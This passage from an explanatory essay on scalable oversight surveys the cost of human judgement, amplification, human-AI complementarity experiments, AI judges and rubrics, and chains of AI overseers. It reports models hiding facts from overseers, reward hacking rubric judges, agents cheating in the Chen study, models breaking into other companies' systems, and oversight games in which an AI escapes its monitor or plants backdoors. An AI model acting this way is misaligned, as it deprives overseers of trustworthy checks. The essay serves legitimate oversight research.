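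Shlegeris accepts that his distinction between actions people are unable to check and actions they can't afford to check disappears when checking one action would take more than the project's entire budget. But he thinks much of the danger comes from early transformative systems that are not much smarter than people. He finds it implausible that a dangerous action by such a system could pass a check that used the project's whole budget, but very plausible that it could pass the check a developer would actually pay for.

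On this view, the developer has to choose h, the time for each judgement, as well as n. The choice depends on sample efficiency, which is how much a model learns from each example. With $10 million to spend at $100 an hour, a developer whose model needs a million judgements can afford six minutes for each. If the model needs only 10,000, each can take ten hours. An expert who needs three hours to find a security hole would miss it in a six-minute review but probably find it in a ten-hour one. More efficient training could therefore make it best to buy fewer, more expensive judgements, even if the total cost stayed the same.

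*Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) tested this trade-off by training models on different mixtures of cheap, less accurate labels and expensive, more accurate ones, then comparing accuracy with cost. In some cases it was best to buy many cheap labels, and in others fewer good ones. In intermediate cases, a mixture gave higher accuracy for less money than either kind alone. This supports treating oversight as a budgeting problem, but the study used language tasks with only two possible answers. Judging hours of an agent's work is far harder, and the best mixture for it could be quite different.

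Current practice still seems to favour quantity. Mechanize explains that reinforcement learning gets less from each example than a human researcher would, so developers need very many training tasks and want cheaper ones. They will pay more per case for evaluations, because the researchers who use the results have little time and learn a lot from each case. Shlegeris's argument suggests that developers would also pay more per training task if models learned as efficiently as researchers do. Experiments in 2026 have tried to reduce how many expert samples training needs.

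### Whether people can keep up

Joe Benton, a researcher who had recently left Anthropic, was much more pessimistic in September 2026. In an interview carried by the Cyprus Mail, he said there is "no way to oversee" AI models "at the scale at which we're training them".

If overseeing a model means reading everything it does in training, the cost supports his argument. Suppose a developer trains on 100,000 tasks with 64 attempts at each, and every attempt produces a transcript that takes 25 hours to read. Reading all 6.4 million would take 80,000 person-years and cost $16 billion at $100 an hour. The Decoder puts OpenAI's entire training budget for 2026 at up to $19 billion.

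Reading 0.1% of the transcripts, the proportion from 2017, would cost $16 million and take 80 person-years. Shlegeris's argument requires only about this much reading, provided the model learns enough from the sample. But a small sample is much worse at catching rare disasters. If one attempt in a million contained a dangerous action, the run would have about six such attempts, and a random 0.1% sample would have less than a 1% chance of including any. Reviewers could improve their odds by having an AI flag suspicious attempts, but they would then depend on the AI to flag the right ones.

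*Quick thoughts on "scalable oversight" / "super-human feedback" research* claims more broadly that all the human labour available will be insufficient for robust alignment, but it gives no calculation. It describes the opposite view as roughly the default among researchers, who think that a few thousand examples seem to be good enough in practice and that, in the limit, developers could "just pay everyone to provide feedback".

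Paying everyone works only for judgements that anyone can make. If only a few thousand people can assess a certain kind of research, no wage will get 80,000 person-years of work from them in time for a training run. Current developers don't seem to have reached that point. One supplier told Barber and Denain that finding experts "isn't that hard", and that managing them and controlling the quality of their work is harder. The post mostly recommends making training more sample-efficient, which Shlegeris also thinks would help, but it gives a less hopeful view of how far current methods can go.

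Benton also worried that if companies keep developing AI at this pace, they won't see problems fast enough to fix them. The Cyprus Mail reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently acknowledged that their models broke into other companies' systems during testing. Most of these break-ins had happened months earlier and without the developers' knowledge. More reviewers might have found them sooner, if they had been looking at the right records. But the developer would still have had to work out the cause, change the training and check the new model, and repeat those steps after each failed fix.

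## Whether human judgement improves or worsens oversight

Human judgement is worth the loss in competitiveness only if it is good enough. A system that learns from people may be limited to what people could have worked out for themselves, and it may also learn their mistakes. Either problem would add to the performance tax.

### What a tree of people can do

When M learns by imitation, it can be at most as capable as HCH, the tree of people it is meant to copy. HCH may not be capable enough to solve problems that need the flashes of insight Hubinger mentions. A mathematician, for example, may suddenly see that a problem about shapes is really a problem about equations, and be unable to name any subquestions that led there. A person in the tree can still have an insight about their piece of the problem. But some insights may come only to someone who has worked on the whole problem for months,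 and nobody in the tree does that, so adding more people wouldn't help.

Training M to win the approval of Amp(M) might lift this ceiling. People often recognise good ideas that they would never have had, so a model that learns from their approval could produce arguments that no one in HCH would. Hubinger thinks training might also become more efficient, because evaluating an answer is usually easier than writing one.

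But M can also earn approval with ideas that sound convincing and are wrong. The developer will notice the system performing badly if the flaws show up quickly, but if they take years to appear, as they might in a forecast of passenger numbers for a new railway, the system will look better than it is until then. Hubinger adds that M might learn to hide facts from H. A developer could instead have H score each answer by how close it is to what H would have said before seeing it. That could make HCH the target again, and presumably restore the ceiling.

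### Whether small pieces of thought add up

Yudkowsky doubts that a tree of people could do advanced research. In a written exchange with Christiano, he imagined many copies of a worker who starts the day knowing only arithmetic, can learn algebra by the evening and then stops for good. He asked how they could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that uses the curvature of the error function. He chose this example because he knew of no everyday metaphor that would let someone without calculus design anything with it.

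Perhaps the workers could produce a powerful design by following the steps of a program that none of them understood. Yudkowsky compares this to John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese produces fluent replies by following written rules for arranging Chinese symbols. The man has no say over what the replies mean. Similarly, a tree of kind and careful people might produce such a design without any of them being able to tell whether it would do harm.

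Christiano agrees that a system made of good parts isn't necessarily good. He argues that a system goes wrong when some process inside it optimises for the wrong thing. So he wants to start with weak agents that contain no such process, combine them without introducing one, and repeat. He also accepts that amplification can do no better than a person who thinks for as long as they like. But he expects people to reach good enough answers eventually, even if each works only for a short time. He thinks the disagreement is about how far people can split up intellectual work, and he would like to settle it with experiments on simple tasks.

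In a later experiment by Xu and colleagues (2026), described by Shi and colleagues, a model divided up tasks and gave people the parts it was least sure of. This helped with factual questions and reading comprehension but failed completely at detecting deception. The subtasks covered what a conversation was about but lost the original question of whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. Because a model chose the subtasks, the result is weak evidence about how well people would choose them. It does show that splitting the work can lose the purpose of the oversight, which is close to Yudkowsky's worry that nobody in the tree has the whole picture.

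The difficulty in Yudkowsky's example depends heavily on the one-day limit, which comes from the budget. He thinks the difficulty would be smaller if the tree consisted of long-lived people as able as Christiano. As he understood the plan, people would work for a day at most because developers couldn't collect enough examples if each took a month. At $100 an hour, 10,000 examples would cost $8 million if each took one eight-hour day, and $160 million if each took 20 working days. A developer might therefore be able to raise the ceiling on the tree's ability by spending more and waiting longer.

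Yudkowsky also questions whether M could copy people closely enough. Building a program that beats a great Go player is easier than building one that imitates him so well that a scholar can't tell the difference. If the same is true of thinking in general, AI that can imitate people exactly may arrive only after AI that outperforms them, and a developer who waits for it will lose the lead. Christiano would accept inexact imitations that make many mistakes, as long as the mistakes make them less capable without making them pursue harmful ends. To ensure that, he wants a smarter overseer with some insight into M's reasoning, which he considers a hard, unsolved problem.

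Yudkowsky and Christiano largely agree about how much inefficiency would be too much. Yudkowsky would be interested in a method that needed about 20 times as much computation, but not one that needed a million times as much. Christiano is stricter and thinks even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly doom the method.

### How a weaker judge can help a stronger one

It is easier to measure how well people judge the outputs of existing AI systems. An AI judge is now more accurate than the average person on some of these tasks, but people can still improve the result if they judge the right outputs.

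Suppose, for illustration, that a developer has 1,000 outputs to check and that the AI judge gives a confidence score with each verdict.

| Correct verdicts | 800 outputs with high AI confidence | 200 outputs with low AI confidence | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI judges everything | 768 | 132 | 900 |
| Person judges everything | 656 | 144 | 800 |
| AI judges the first group, person the second | 768 | 144 | 912 |

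The person is less accurate than the AI overall, at 80% against 90%. But when the AI's confidence is low, its accuracy drops from 96% to 66%, while the person's accuracy on the same outputs drops only from 82% to 72%. Sending the uncertain outputs to the person therefore gives 12 more correct verdicts than using the AI alone, and the person judges a fifth of the outputs. If the developer sent the person 200 outputs at random instead, the expected number of correct verdicts would fall from 912 to 880.

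The gain of 12 is a net figure. Among the 200 uncertain outputs, the person might correct 40 of the AI's mistakes and make 28 new ones. Shi and colleagues call the share of items on which the human is right and the AI wrong the *opportunity*, written Ω, and the share on which the AI is right and the human wrong the *risk*, written R. If a process always chose the correct answer whenever either judge had it, then

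gain over the better judge = the smaller of Ω and R

If the two judges make exactly the same mistakes, both shares are zero and the second judge is useless. If they make different mistakes, the second judge helps only when there is some way to tell which one to trust. In the example, the AI's confidence is a fairly good guide.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in a real task. The Google DeepMind team took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's model Gemini had given to users, and asked whether each was factually accurate. An AI judge searched the web, picked out quotations and reasoned from them to a verdict, repeating this 50 times for each sentence. Its answer was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of valid runs that agreed. The human judges were 475 people recruited through Prolific, a website for finding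 research participants, and the team didn't select them for skill at fact-checking. Labels from high-quality raters served as the correct answers.

| Who judged | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| Individual people, on average | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of several people | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with people's majority vote where AI confidence was 62% or lower | 89.3% |
| The same, with people also seeing evidence that the AI had found | 91.3% |

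In the mixed process, people judged only 280 sentences. On those, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the people's majority vote was right 71.3% of the time, a difference of about 30 sentences. Compared with using the AI alone, human judgement lowered overall accuracy by seven points when people judged every sentence, but raised it by 1.6 points when they judged only these 280.

The improvement took an estimated 61 hours of work, since each of the 280 sentences had 5.5 ratings on average and people completed about 25 ratings an hour. That is about two hours for each additional correct verdict, or $30 at $15 an hour, which is roughly what Shi and colleagues later offered on the same website. This may be cheap for an evaluation used to decide whether to release a model, but it is expensive for one training example among millions.

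The team chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences it used to measure the gain, so the gain could be smaller on new sentences. It also measured only the accuracy of the verdicts, not how much a model trained on them would improve.

### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues tested whether the AI could help people with sentences where the AI's confidence was low. They compared unaided raters with nine groups who saw different parts of the AI's work. Some saw only search results, while others also saw quotations, reasoning, a verdict, a confidence score or some combination of these.

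The most complete displays made people rely too much on the AI. When raters saw the evidence, reasoning and verdict together, they were right on 86% of the sentences that the AI had judged correctly, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. But they did significantly worse than unaided raters on the sentences that the AI had got wrong, which cancelled out the benefit. Showing a verdict with only a confidence score had a similar effect, although a verdict on its own did not clearly mislead people.

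Evidence without a verdict worked better. Raters who saw search results and selected quotations were right on 79.3% of the sentences that the AI had judged correctly, and on 64.0% of those it had got wrong, compared with 61.5% for unaided raters. The last difference is too small to count as an improvement, but at least the help did no harm. The AI may find useful pages and then draw the wrong conclusion from them, and on sentences where its confidence is low its conclusions are often wrong. Showing only the evidence gives people the benefit of the search and makes them do the reasoning themselves. (Two opposing AI arguments, in a simple form of debate, neither misled people nor helped them.)

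The benefit disappeared in a later round with the same pool of raters, who had become more practised. The average accuracy of unaided individuals on the full set rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. Evidence no longer helped them, and the display with reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered their accuracy. Sending uncertain sentences to people was still more accurate, at 90.3%, than using either judge alone. Practice may also have contributed to the earlier 91.3%, because the team had opened that experiment to people who had already taken part.

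### When adding people does not help

Fact-checking with web search seems to be a favourable case. In their 2026 follow-up, Shi and colleagues tried eight sets of tasks, including recognising lies told by AI models, unsafe plans for robots and sabotage by AI agents. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items.

Committees of three people were right on 62.5% of the items, and Anthropic's model Sonnet on 65.3%. The committee was right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7%, and the reverse was true on 15.5%. Perfect selection between their answers would therefore have been right on 78.0%, 12.7 points more than Sonnet alone. A second AI could not easily replace the people, because the errors of Sonnet and Gemini overlapped more with each other than with people's errors. On the test items, perfect selection between the two models would have reached 74.9%, compared with 78–79% for people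 paired with either model.

The researchers captured almost none of this. They tried 260 combinations of task set, confidence measure and pairing of people with a model. For each one they took whichever routing rule did best on the test items, which should overstate the method's performance. Some combinations helped, but the average result was still 0.3 points below the better judge alone. The confidence scores were too weak a guide. Sonnet's stated confidence is higher for a randomly chosen correct answer than for a randomly chosen incorrect one about 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The figure for agreement within the human committee is 64%. Rescaling the scores to match actual accuracy more closely didn't necessarily make them better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

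The potential gain of 12.7 points is probably also higher than a developer would find in everyday oversight. The researchers kept only tasks on which a screening model scored below 70%, because a nearly perfect judge leaves little for a second one to add. This ruled out many candidate tasks. On one of them, finding backdoors planted in code, the model already scored 95.8%. A developer would gain very little by adding people there, unless the few cases the model missed were the dangerous ones.

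AI assistance made people's judgements less distinct from the AI's. In one version, people saw three possible answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short justification. Their overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%, but it fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the items Sonnet got wrong and rose on the items Sonnet got right. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another on the list was right, people seldom picked the right one. On the lie-detection task, they did so only 11% of the time.

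In the other version, Gemini divided each task into parts and filled in those it was confident about, leaving the others to the person. That resembles amplification, except that the AI does the dividing. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but accuracy on the items Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. On the questions about different cultures, Gemini filled in 96% of the parts, so people mostly checked its answers. Neither version gave people evidence from a web search. Shi and colleagues can't show that they assigned participants to the versions at random, so differences between the groups may explain part of the result.

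A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would miss this loss. If the people paid to check the AI agree with it more often, both when it is right and when it is wrong, they will look like better judges but correct fewer of its errors.

More time and better pay don't reliably solve the problem. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested people on difficult two-choice questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They told participants that the AI was usually but not always right, and its answers were correct 75% of the time.

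In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each, before and after a conversation with an OpenAI model. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored higher by accepting the model's original answers. Half of them had first read arguments from the model for both possible answers. Reading these arguments made no clear difference to accuracy overall but improved it on the questions the model had got wrong. Some people caught errors by questioning the model until it contradicted itself. Recchia and colleagues doubt that this would work on a model that can keep a false story consistent.

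The second experiment gave people far more opportunity to check the AI's answers. The researchers hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, at $17.50 a question, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. All of them saw an answer from GPT-4, and half also received AI-written suggestions about what to look up. Those with suggestions were right 73% of the time and those without 74%, so neither group beat the 75% they would have scored by always agreeing with GPT-4. Both groups became more confident in the AI's answer after doing their research, even when it was wrong. In a second wave, the researchers offered $15 for each correct answer, and people still became more confident in wrong answers.

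Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and believe information that supports what one already thinks. Someone who finds that a few of the AI's claims are true may start to trust its conclusion, although the mistake is elsewhere. This may happen even if the overseer hasn't seen the AI's answer. A person who has to decide whether a powerful model is safe can guess that its answer would be yes, and may expect a system that is good at everything else to be right about this too.

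Ten other people researched the same questions without an AI answer and were right 73% of the time on average. Two scored 87.5% and 89.6%, higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, while another two scored 50% and 58%. The group is too small to prove that working without AI answers helps, but the spread in scores suggests that a developer could gain more from finding the best judges than from giving average ones an assistant.

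In an earlier, more encouraging experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), people who talked to a model beat both unaided people and the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and think people may have succeeded partly by answering the factual questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. This strategy is sensible, but it works less well as models come to know nearly everything their overseers know.

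Recchia and colleagues also summarise a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. They tended to lose accuracy when making decisions and to gain when creating content. The pair usually beat both the human and the AI alone when the human was the better of the two, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The average loss disappeared in the studies from 2022 and 2023. Most of the experiments tested older systems, so their average is weak evidence about today's models. The difference between the cases where the human was better and those where the AI was better is more useful, because it suggests that a human who adds value now may stop doing so as the AI improves.

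### Accuracy and authority

Jain and colleagues describe human preferences as an area in which people are more accurate than AI by definition. Whether a city should run slower buses to reach its poorest district, for instance, depends on what its residents want, whereas the height of a mountain doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. An AI judge might forecast passenger numbers better than any planner, and might even predict which plan the residents would choose, but its prediction is right only if it matches their choice.

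This gives authority to the residents, but not automatically to a hired rater. In one of the task sets Shi and colleagues used, raters compare two AI replies from a conversation, and the correct answer is the reply the original participant preferred. The rater has to guess what somebody else wanted, just as the AI does. A developer who keeps paid raters for the sake of human values should therefore ask whose values they represent.

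People can also exercise authority without judging many outputs. Jain and colleagues expect that even if AI judges did all the rating during training, people would still help train and evaluate those judges or write the rules they apply. This work might cost far less than having people check facts. But developers would have to keep collecting human judgement, because values change and Jain and colleagues think AI is unlikely to work out what people want in completely new situations without asking them.

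Another reason Jain and colleagues give for keeping people is that an AI judge might become capable of scheming and could then sabotage the ratings. High accuracy on a set of test sentences wouldn't rule this out, since the judge could behave well on the test. People scheme too, but institutions have long experience of guarding against it.

Testing will also become harder. All these experiments compared the judges with correct answers, which Jain and colleagues expect to become harder to collect as AI improves. For some questions, such as moral ones, there may already be no good way to get them. Without correct answers, a company could not use accuracy to check whether removing its human judges had made oversight better or worse.

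## Replacing the human judge with AI judges

Companies began replacing human judges years before anyone had settled how to run such a check. They have three main substitutes: an AI that applies written principles, an AI that marks answers against a rubric, and a program that tests the output. All three still rely on human judgement, but at an earlier stage, where people make far fewer decisions and each decision shapes more of the training.

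### Written principles

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic trained an assistant to be harmless without using any human labels of harmful outputs. Instead, people wrote a "constitution" of about ten short principles.

Training had two stages. In the first, a model that people had already trained to be helpful answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. The researchers then had the model criticise its answer using a randomly drawn principle and rewrite it. For example, when a prompt asked how to get into a neighbour's wifi, the model's first answer recommended an app, its critique was that this would invade the neighbour's privacy, and its rewritten answer advised against it. The researchers could repeat the critique and rewrite several times before training a new model on the rewritten answers.

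In the second stage, the new model wrote two answers to each prompt, and an AI judge chose the one that better fitted a principle. The rest worked like RLHF, with the AI's choices in place of people's.

Crowdworkers preferred the result to assistants trained on human labels for harmlessness. This may be partly because crowdworkers in an earlier project had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, so the assistant had learned to dodge controversial questions. With written principles, the researchers could change the goal without collecting new human labels. The comparison somewhat favoured the new method, though, because the researchers told the crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive answer when two were equally harmless.

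People still wrote the principles and many of the prompts, supplied all the labels for helpfulness, and made the final comparison. Bai and colleagues say they chose the principles in a "fairly ad hoc" way and that a larger group should redevelop them. Ten principles are at least few enough for anyone to take in, unlike tens of thousands of labels. But Bai and colleagues also warn that automating supervision may obscure how an AI system reaches its decisions.

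In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google compared AI labels with human ones on equal terms, which the previous experiment had not done. They ran the same training process once with labels from people and once with labels from Google's language model PaLM 2, then asked people to judge the finished models. The baseline was the model before reinforcement learning.

| What people judged | Baseline | Trained on human labels | Trained on AI labels |
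|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: how often people preferred them to the baseline's | – | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful dialogue: how often people preferred it to the baseline's | – | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless dialogue: share of replies that people rated harmless | 64% | 76% | 88% |

When people compared the two trained models directly on summaries and helpful dialogue, they had no clear preference. Some of the improvement over the baseline came from longer responses. After the researchers adjusted for length, the AI-trained model's score on summaries fell from 71% to 59%, and the human-trained model's fell from 73% to 61%.

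The AI's labels for summaries agreed with people's about 78% of the time, so it is a little surprising that the two models turned out equally good. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes the change as replacing the probability that a person would prefer an answer with the probability that an AI model would. The AI's preferences come from its earlier training, which includes a great deal of human writing, so human judgement is still present. But it is mixed in with everything else the model has learned, and nobody can extract it and inspect it as they can a list of principles.

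### What the AI judge saves

Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label for a pair of summaries cost $0.06 and a human label $0.67, at 2023 prices. The AI price covers two passes, each of which involved reading about 830 tokens and writing 61. The second pass reversed the order of the summaries, because the order affected the AI's choice. The human price covers reading 304 words. Neither price includes training raters or setting up the AI.

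Labelling the dataset's 92,000 comparisons would cost about $5,500 with AI and $62,000 with people. That saving would barely matter to a developer with a billion-dollar training run, but the time would. People reading 250 words a minute would need nearly 1,900 hours just to read the material, and they would have to start again whenever the goal changed.

The cost difference grows as the work gets longer. Even at the 2023 price of three cents per 1,000 tokens, an AI could read a 500,000-token transcript for $15. A person who spent 25 hours on it at $100 an hour would cost $2,500.

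### Rubrics and automatic tests

Ten general principles are an imprecise guide for judging a medical answer. A rubric is more precise because it breaks the judgement into specific points. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) used an AI model to write between 7 and 20 points for each question in medicine and science, and to label each point as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. A rubric for a question about chest pain, for instance, might make it essential to recommend urgent care. An AI judge then scored answers against the rubric, and the scores became the reward.

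Human-written rubrics were scarce in these fields, so the researchers gave the AI a reference answer to each question in place of an expert's guidance. Human judgement went into the reference answers, and anything they left out was likely to be missing from the rubric too.

A program can replace the AI judge when a task has a clear right answer. It may compare the final answer to a maths problem with the correct one, or run unit tests, which check that a piece of code gives the expected output. People exercise their judgement by choosing the test. Someone who tests a sorting program only by looking at the sorted list has decided, perhaps without thinking about it, that readable code doesn't matter. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) stresses that this approach depends on having a verifiable truth.

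Developers can combine rubrics with automatic checks, and rubrics are useful even where a program can check the result. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes work in which a rubric penalised false steps in mathematical reasoning that a check of the final answer would have accepted. In another case, automatic checks for closed problems and rubrics for open ones worked better together than either did alone.

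### What developers say they use now

The largest developers use both human and AI judgement, but their public descriptions are too general to show how much of the training signal comes from each. Anthropic published a new constitution in January 2026 and explained that its model Claude uses the document to write training data and rank responses, which the company then uses to train later versions of Claude.

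People still do some of the ranking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the company hires workers through data platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Its *Training Data Summary* (2026) for the same model lists synthetic text and the preference data used in reinforcement learning. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 learned partly from material that human trainers and researchers provided or generated.

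Testing is becoming more automated as well. Anthropic's alignment assessment of Opus 5 included an automated audit of the model's behaviour and a review of the assessment by Claude. Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Claude Opus 4.6* that most of an earlier system card was Claude evaluating Claude. The experiments of 2022 and 2023 were convincing largely because people judged the finished models. If AI judges do both the training and the final testing, a mistake they make in training may go unnoticed in the test.

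### Errors that the judge and the model share

A simple equation in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows why some mistakes matter more than others:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

A judge's scores can contain noise, which is random error, and bias, which is consistent overrating of things like length, flattery or an answer's claims about its own quality. Suppose an accurate summary deserves 7 points and gets 7 on average, while a padded version deserves 6 but gets 8 because the judge overrates length. Noise mostly averages out over thousands of comparisons, but the bonus for length keeps pushing the model towards padding. Reward hacking begins when training increases the traits the judge overrates rather than true quality.

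Adding more judges reduces random noise but not the errors the judges share. Averaging the scores of four independent judges halves the typical size of the noise, but if all four add two points for length, so does the average. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) cites evidence that groups of reward models share systematic errors, so combining them reduces hacking without eliminating it. An AI judge and the model it trains are especially likely to share errors when the same developer trained both on much the same data. If both have learned the same false claim, the judge will reward the model for repeating it.

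People share biases too, and the raters in the Google experiment seem to have preferred longer summaries. But people's mistakes overlap less with an AI's than a second AI's mistakes would.

Models can still fool an AI judge that grades with a rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions models that learned to do this by adding long evaluations of their own answers. One remedy is to drop some of the rubric's criteria at random at each training step, so that the model doesn't train against a fixed rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) argues that such remedies don't repair defects in the rubric itself. For example, dropping criteria at random from a rubric for medical advice won't add a missing criterion about dangerous drug combinations.

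Another remedy is to give the judge a critic. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a stronger model solve programming and logic problems and a weaker one judge whether each solution was correct. They were particularly concerned about wrongly approved solutions, because these teach the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas wrongly rejecting a solution only withholds a reward.

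In the basic version, the stronger model argued for its own solution. Adding an independent critic made the judge more accurate in three of the five pairs of models tested, and reduced the share of wrong solutions it approved by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two pairs, the critic made no difference. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Letting the two sides reply to each other added nothing, so a single round of criticism would work as well and use less compute.

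This is encouraging for developers who want to use cheap judges, but five pairs is a small sample. The researchers also chose problems that a program could mark, so they could tell when the judge was wrong. They consider it untested whether critics would help as much with vaguer tasks, where developers most need an AI judge.

### When each generation judges the next

If Claude ranks the answers that train its successor, and the successor does the same for the next model, small changes in judgement can build up. If each generation agreed with the previous one in 98% of cases, and the changes never cancelled out, only about 82% of the original verdicts would remain unchanged after ten generations.

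Real drift could be much slower, because some changes would cancel out and every generation would use the same written constitution. But successive judges could gradually interpret the same text differently. A judge might come to treat any answer with a warning attached as harmless, and train its successor to do the same. Scores would stay high because the judge's standards would have changed along with the model's behaviour. Collecting fresh human judgements would reveal the change.

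Lee and colleagues found that a model can improve by learning from its own judgement for at least one round. They used the same version of PaLM 2 as both the judge and the starting model for helpful dialogue, and people preferred the trained model to the original 66% of the time. But the study still relied on people to judge the outcome, and one successful round is weak evidence that later rounds would also succeed.

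### Chains of AI overseers

The next model is usually stronger than the one judging it. A developer might deal with this by building a chain, using a trusted AI to oversee a slightly stronger one and, once the developer trusts that one too, using it to oversee a stronger one still. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how often such a chain would work in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*.

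They had AI models play four games in which an overseer, the "Guard", tries to stop an opponent, the "Houdini", from escaping its oversight. Each model got Elo ratings, which come from chess, for how well it played each role. If G is the overseer's rating and H the opponent's, then

chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G) / 400))

An overseer has a 50% chance of winning if the ratings are equal, and about a 9% chance if it is 400 points behind. The researchers measured each model's general ability by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They plotted skill at each game against general ability to estimate how oversight would fare if the strongest AI were 400 points above the first overseer in general ability.

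| Game | What happens | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Two AIs argue for opposing answers and the overseer picks one | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Five villagers try to identify a hidden enemy among them | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | The opponent hides malicious behaviour in a program and the overseer looks for it | 10.0% |
| Wargames | An AI tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to stop it | 9.4% |

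In general, success falls further as the gap widens. For debate it levels off at around 50%, which looks much better than the others but is no better than an overseer would do by picking an answer at random.

These figures already assume the best number of links in the chain. Adding links narrows the ability gap at each step, which makes each step more likely to succeed, but every step has to succeed. In a hypothetical case from Engels and colleagues, the strongest AI is 500 points above the first overseer in general ability and 300 points above it at the oversight game. By their formula, overseeing it directly would succeed 15% of the time. With one AI in between, each of the two steps would have a 43% chance of success, or 18% overall. With two AIs in between, the overall chance would drop to 16%, and with three to 14%. One extra link helps here because an overseer as capable as its opponent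 would have an advantage at this game. Where the opponent has the advantage at equal ability, the researchers find that overseeing the strongest AI directly is best.

Whether greater intelligence favours the overseer depends heavily on the design of the oversight task. In Backdoor Code, a smarter model improves more at attacking than at defending, but in the other three games it improves more at overseeing. Engels and colleagues recommend looking for tasks where the overseer gains more.

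I would be wrong to read the percentages as forecasts for today's systems.

The models date from early 2025 or before, the researchers told them to act deceptively, and the games are far simpler than real oversight. The researchers also tested only single steps, then multiplied the results to estimate the odds for a whole chain. In a real chain, one failure might make the next more likely, or a later overseer might catch an earlier mistake. Whatever the true odds, the developer must already trust the first overseer, and the chain cannot establish that trust by itself.

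### Automated researchers with a benchmark to aim at

AI does much better without human guidance when it has a reliable measure of success. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, published in August 2026 through an Anthropic fellowship, set AI agents to work on ten faults in small language models:

- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken belief
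- deception
- hallucination
- concealing uncertainty
- obeying harmful requests disguised by a jailbreak
- obeying instructions hidden in data (prompt injection)
- power seeking
- reward hacking
- social bias
- privacy violations

Five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each fault at the same time. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and received a score from a separate program. It repeated this process for up to 48 hours. The score measured how far the method had closed the gap between the original model's performance and a perfect result across three to five benchmarks. The program rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

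The best methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking) of the gap. They also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The improvement did not carry over when agents aimed at only one benchmark, so using several varied benchmarks was important.

For comparison, the researchers collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety. The ideas covered seven of the ten faults, and each person had up to eight hours. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, which took them an average of 6.4 hours to surpass. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers paid people $150 an hour. Five agents working for 6.4 hours would therefore cost about $128, plus the cost of the computers used for training, compared with up to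 $1,200 for one person's idea.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as "a direct comparison". People submitted an idea once and could not revise it after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Picking the highest of 150 noisy scores also makes the winner look better than it is. The scoring especially disadvantaged one-off ideas, because a method scored zero overall unless it improved every benchmark. An agent could see which benchmark it had failed to improve and fix the problem, and a fairer test would have let people do the same.

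In a separate test, starting the agents with a human idea didn't improve their results. But people had already made the most important decisions by choosing the faults and the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues suggest a similar division of labour, in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find.

Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 agent runs and excluded the 2.4% in which they detected cheating. Some agents resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance, some built training data that imitated the benchmark, and some hid a step that broke the rules. The researchers could write rules against these tricks because they knew what an honest result should look like.

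The study depends on benchmarks that can measure success. Chen and colleagues contrast this with alignment problems that are hard to supervise, including scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI on work people can't easily judge. In this work, flawed human judgement may miss an automated researcher's mistakes. Amplification is a method for such work, so the study is good evidence that AI can take over well-measured safety research but provides little evidence about whether AI can replace the person in amplification.

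### Whether amplification needs a person

Amplification gives the human a larger role than ordinary training does, because the human chooses the subquestions and combines the answers. But Christiano said in an online discussion that, if amplification works at all, there is a better than even chance that developers could reduce this role to small queries or eliminate it.

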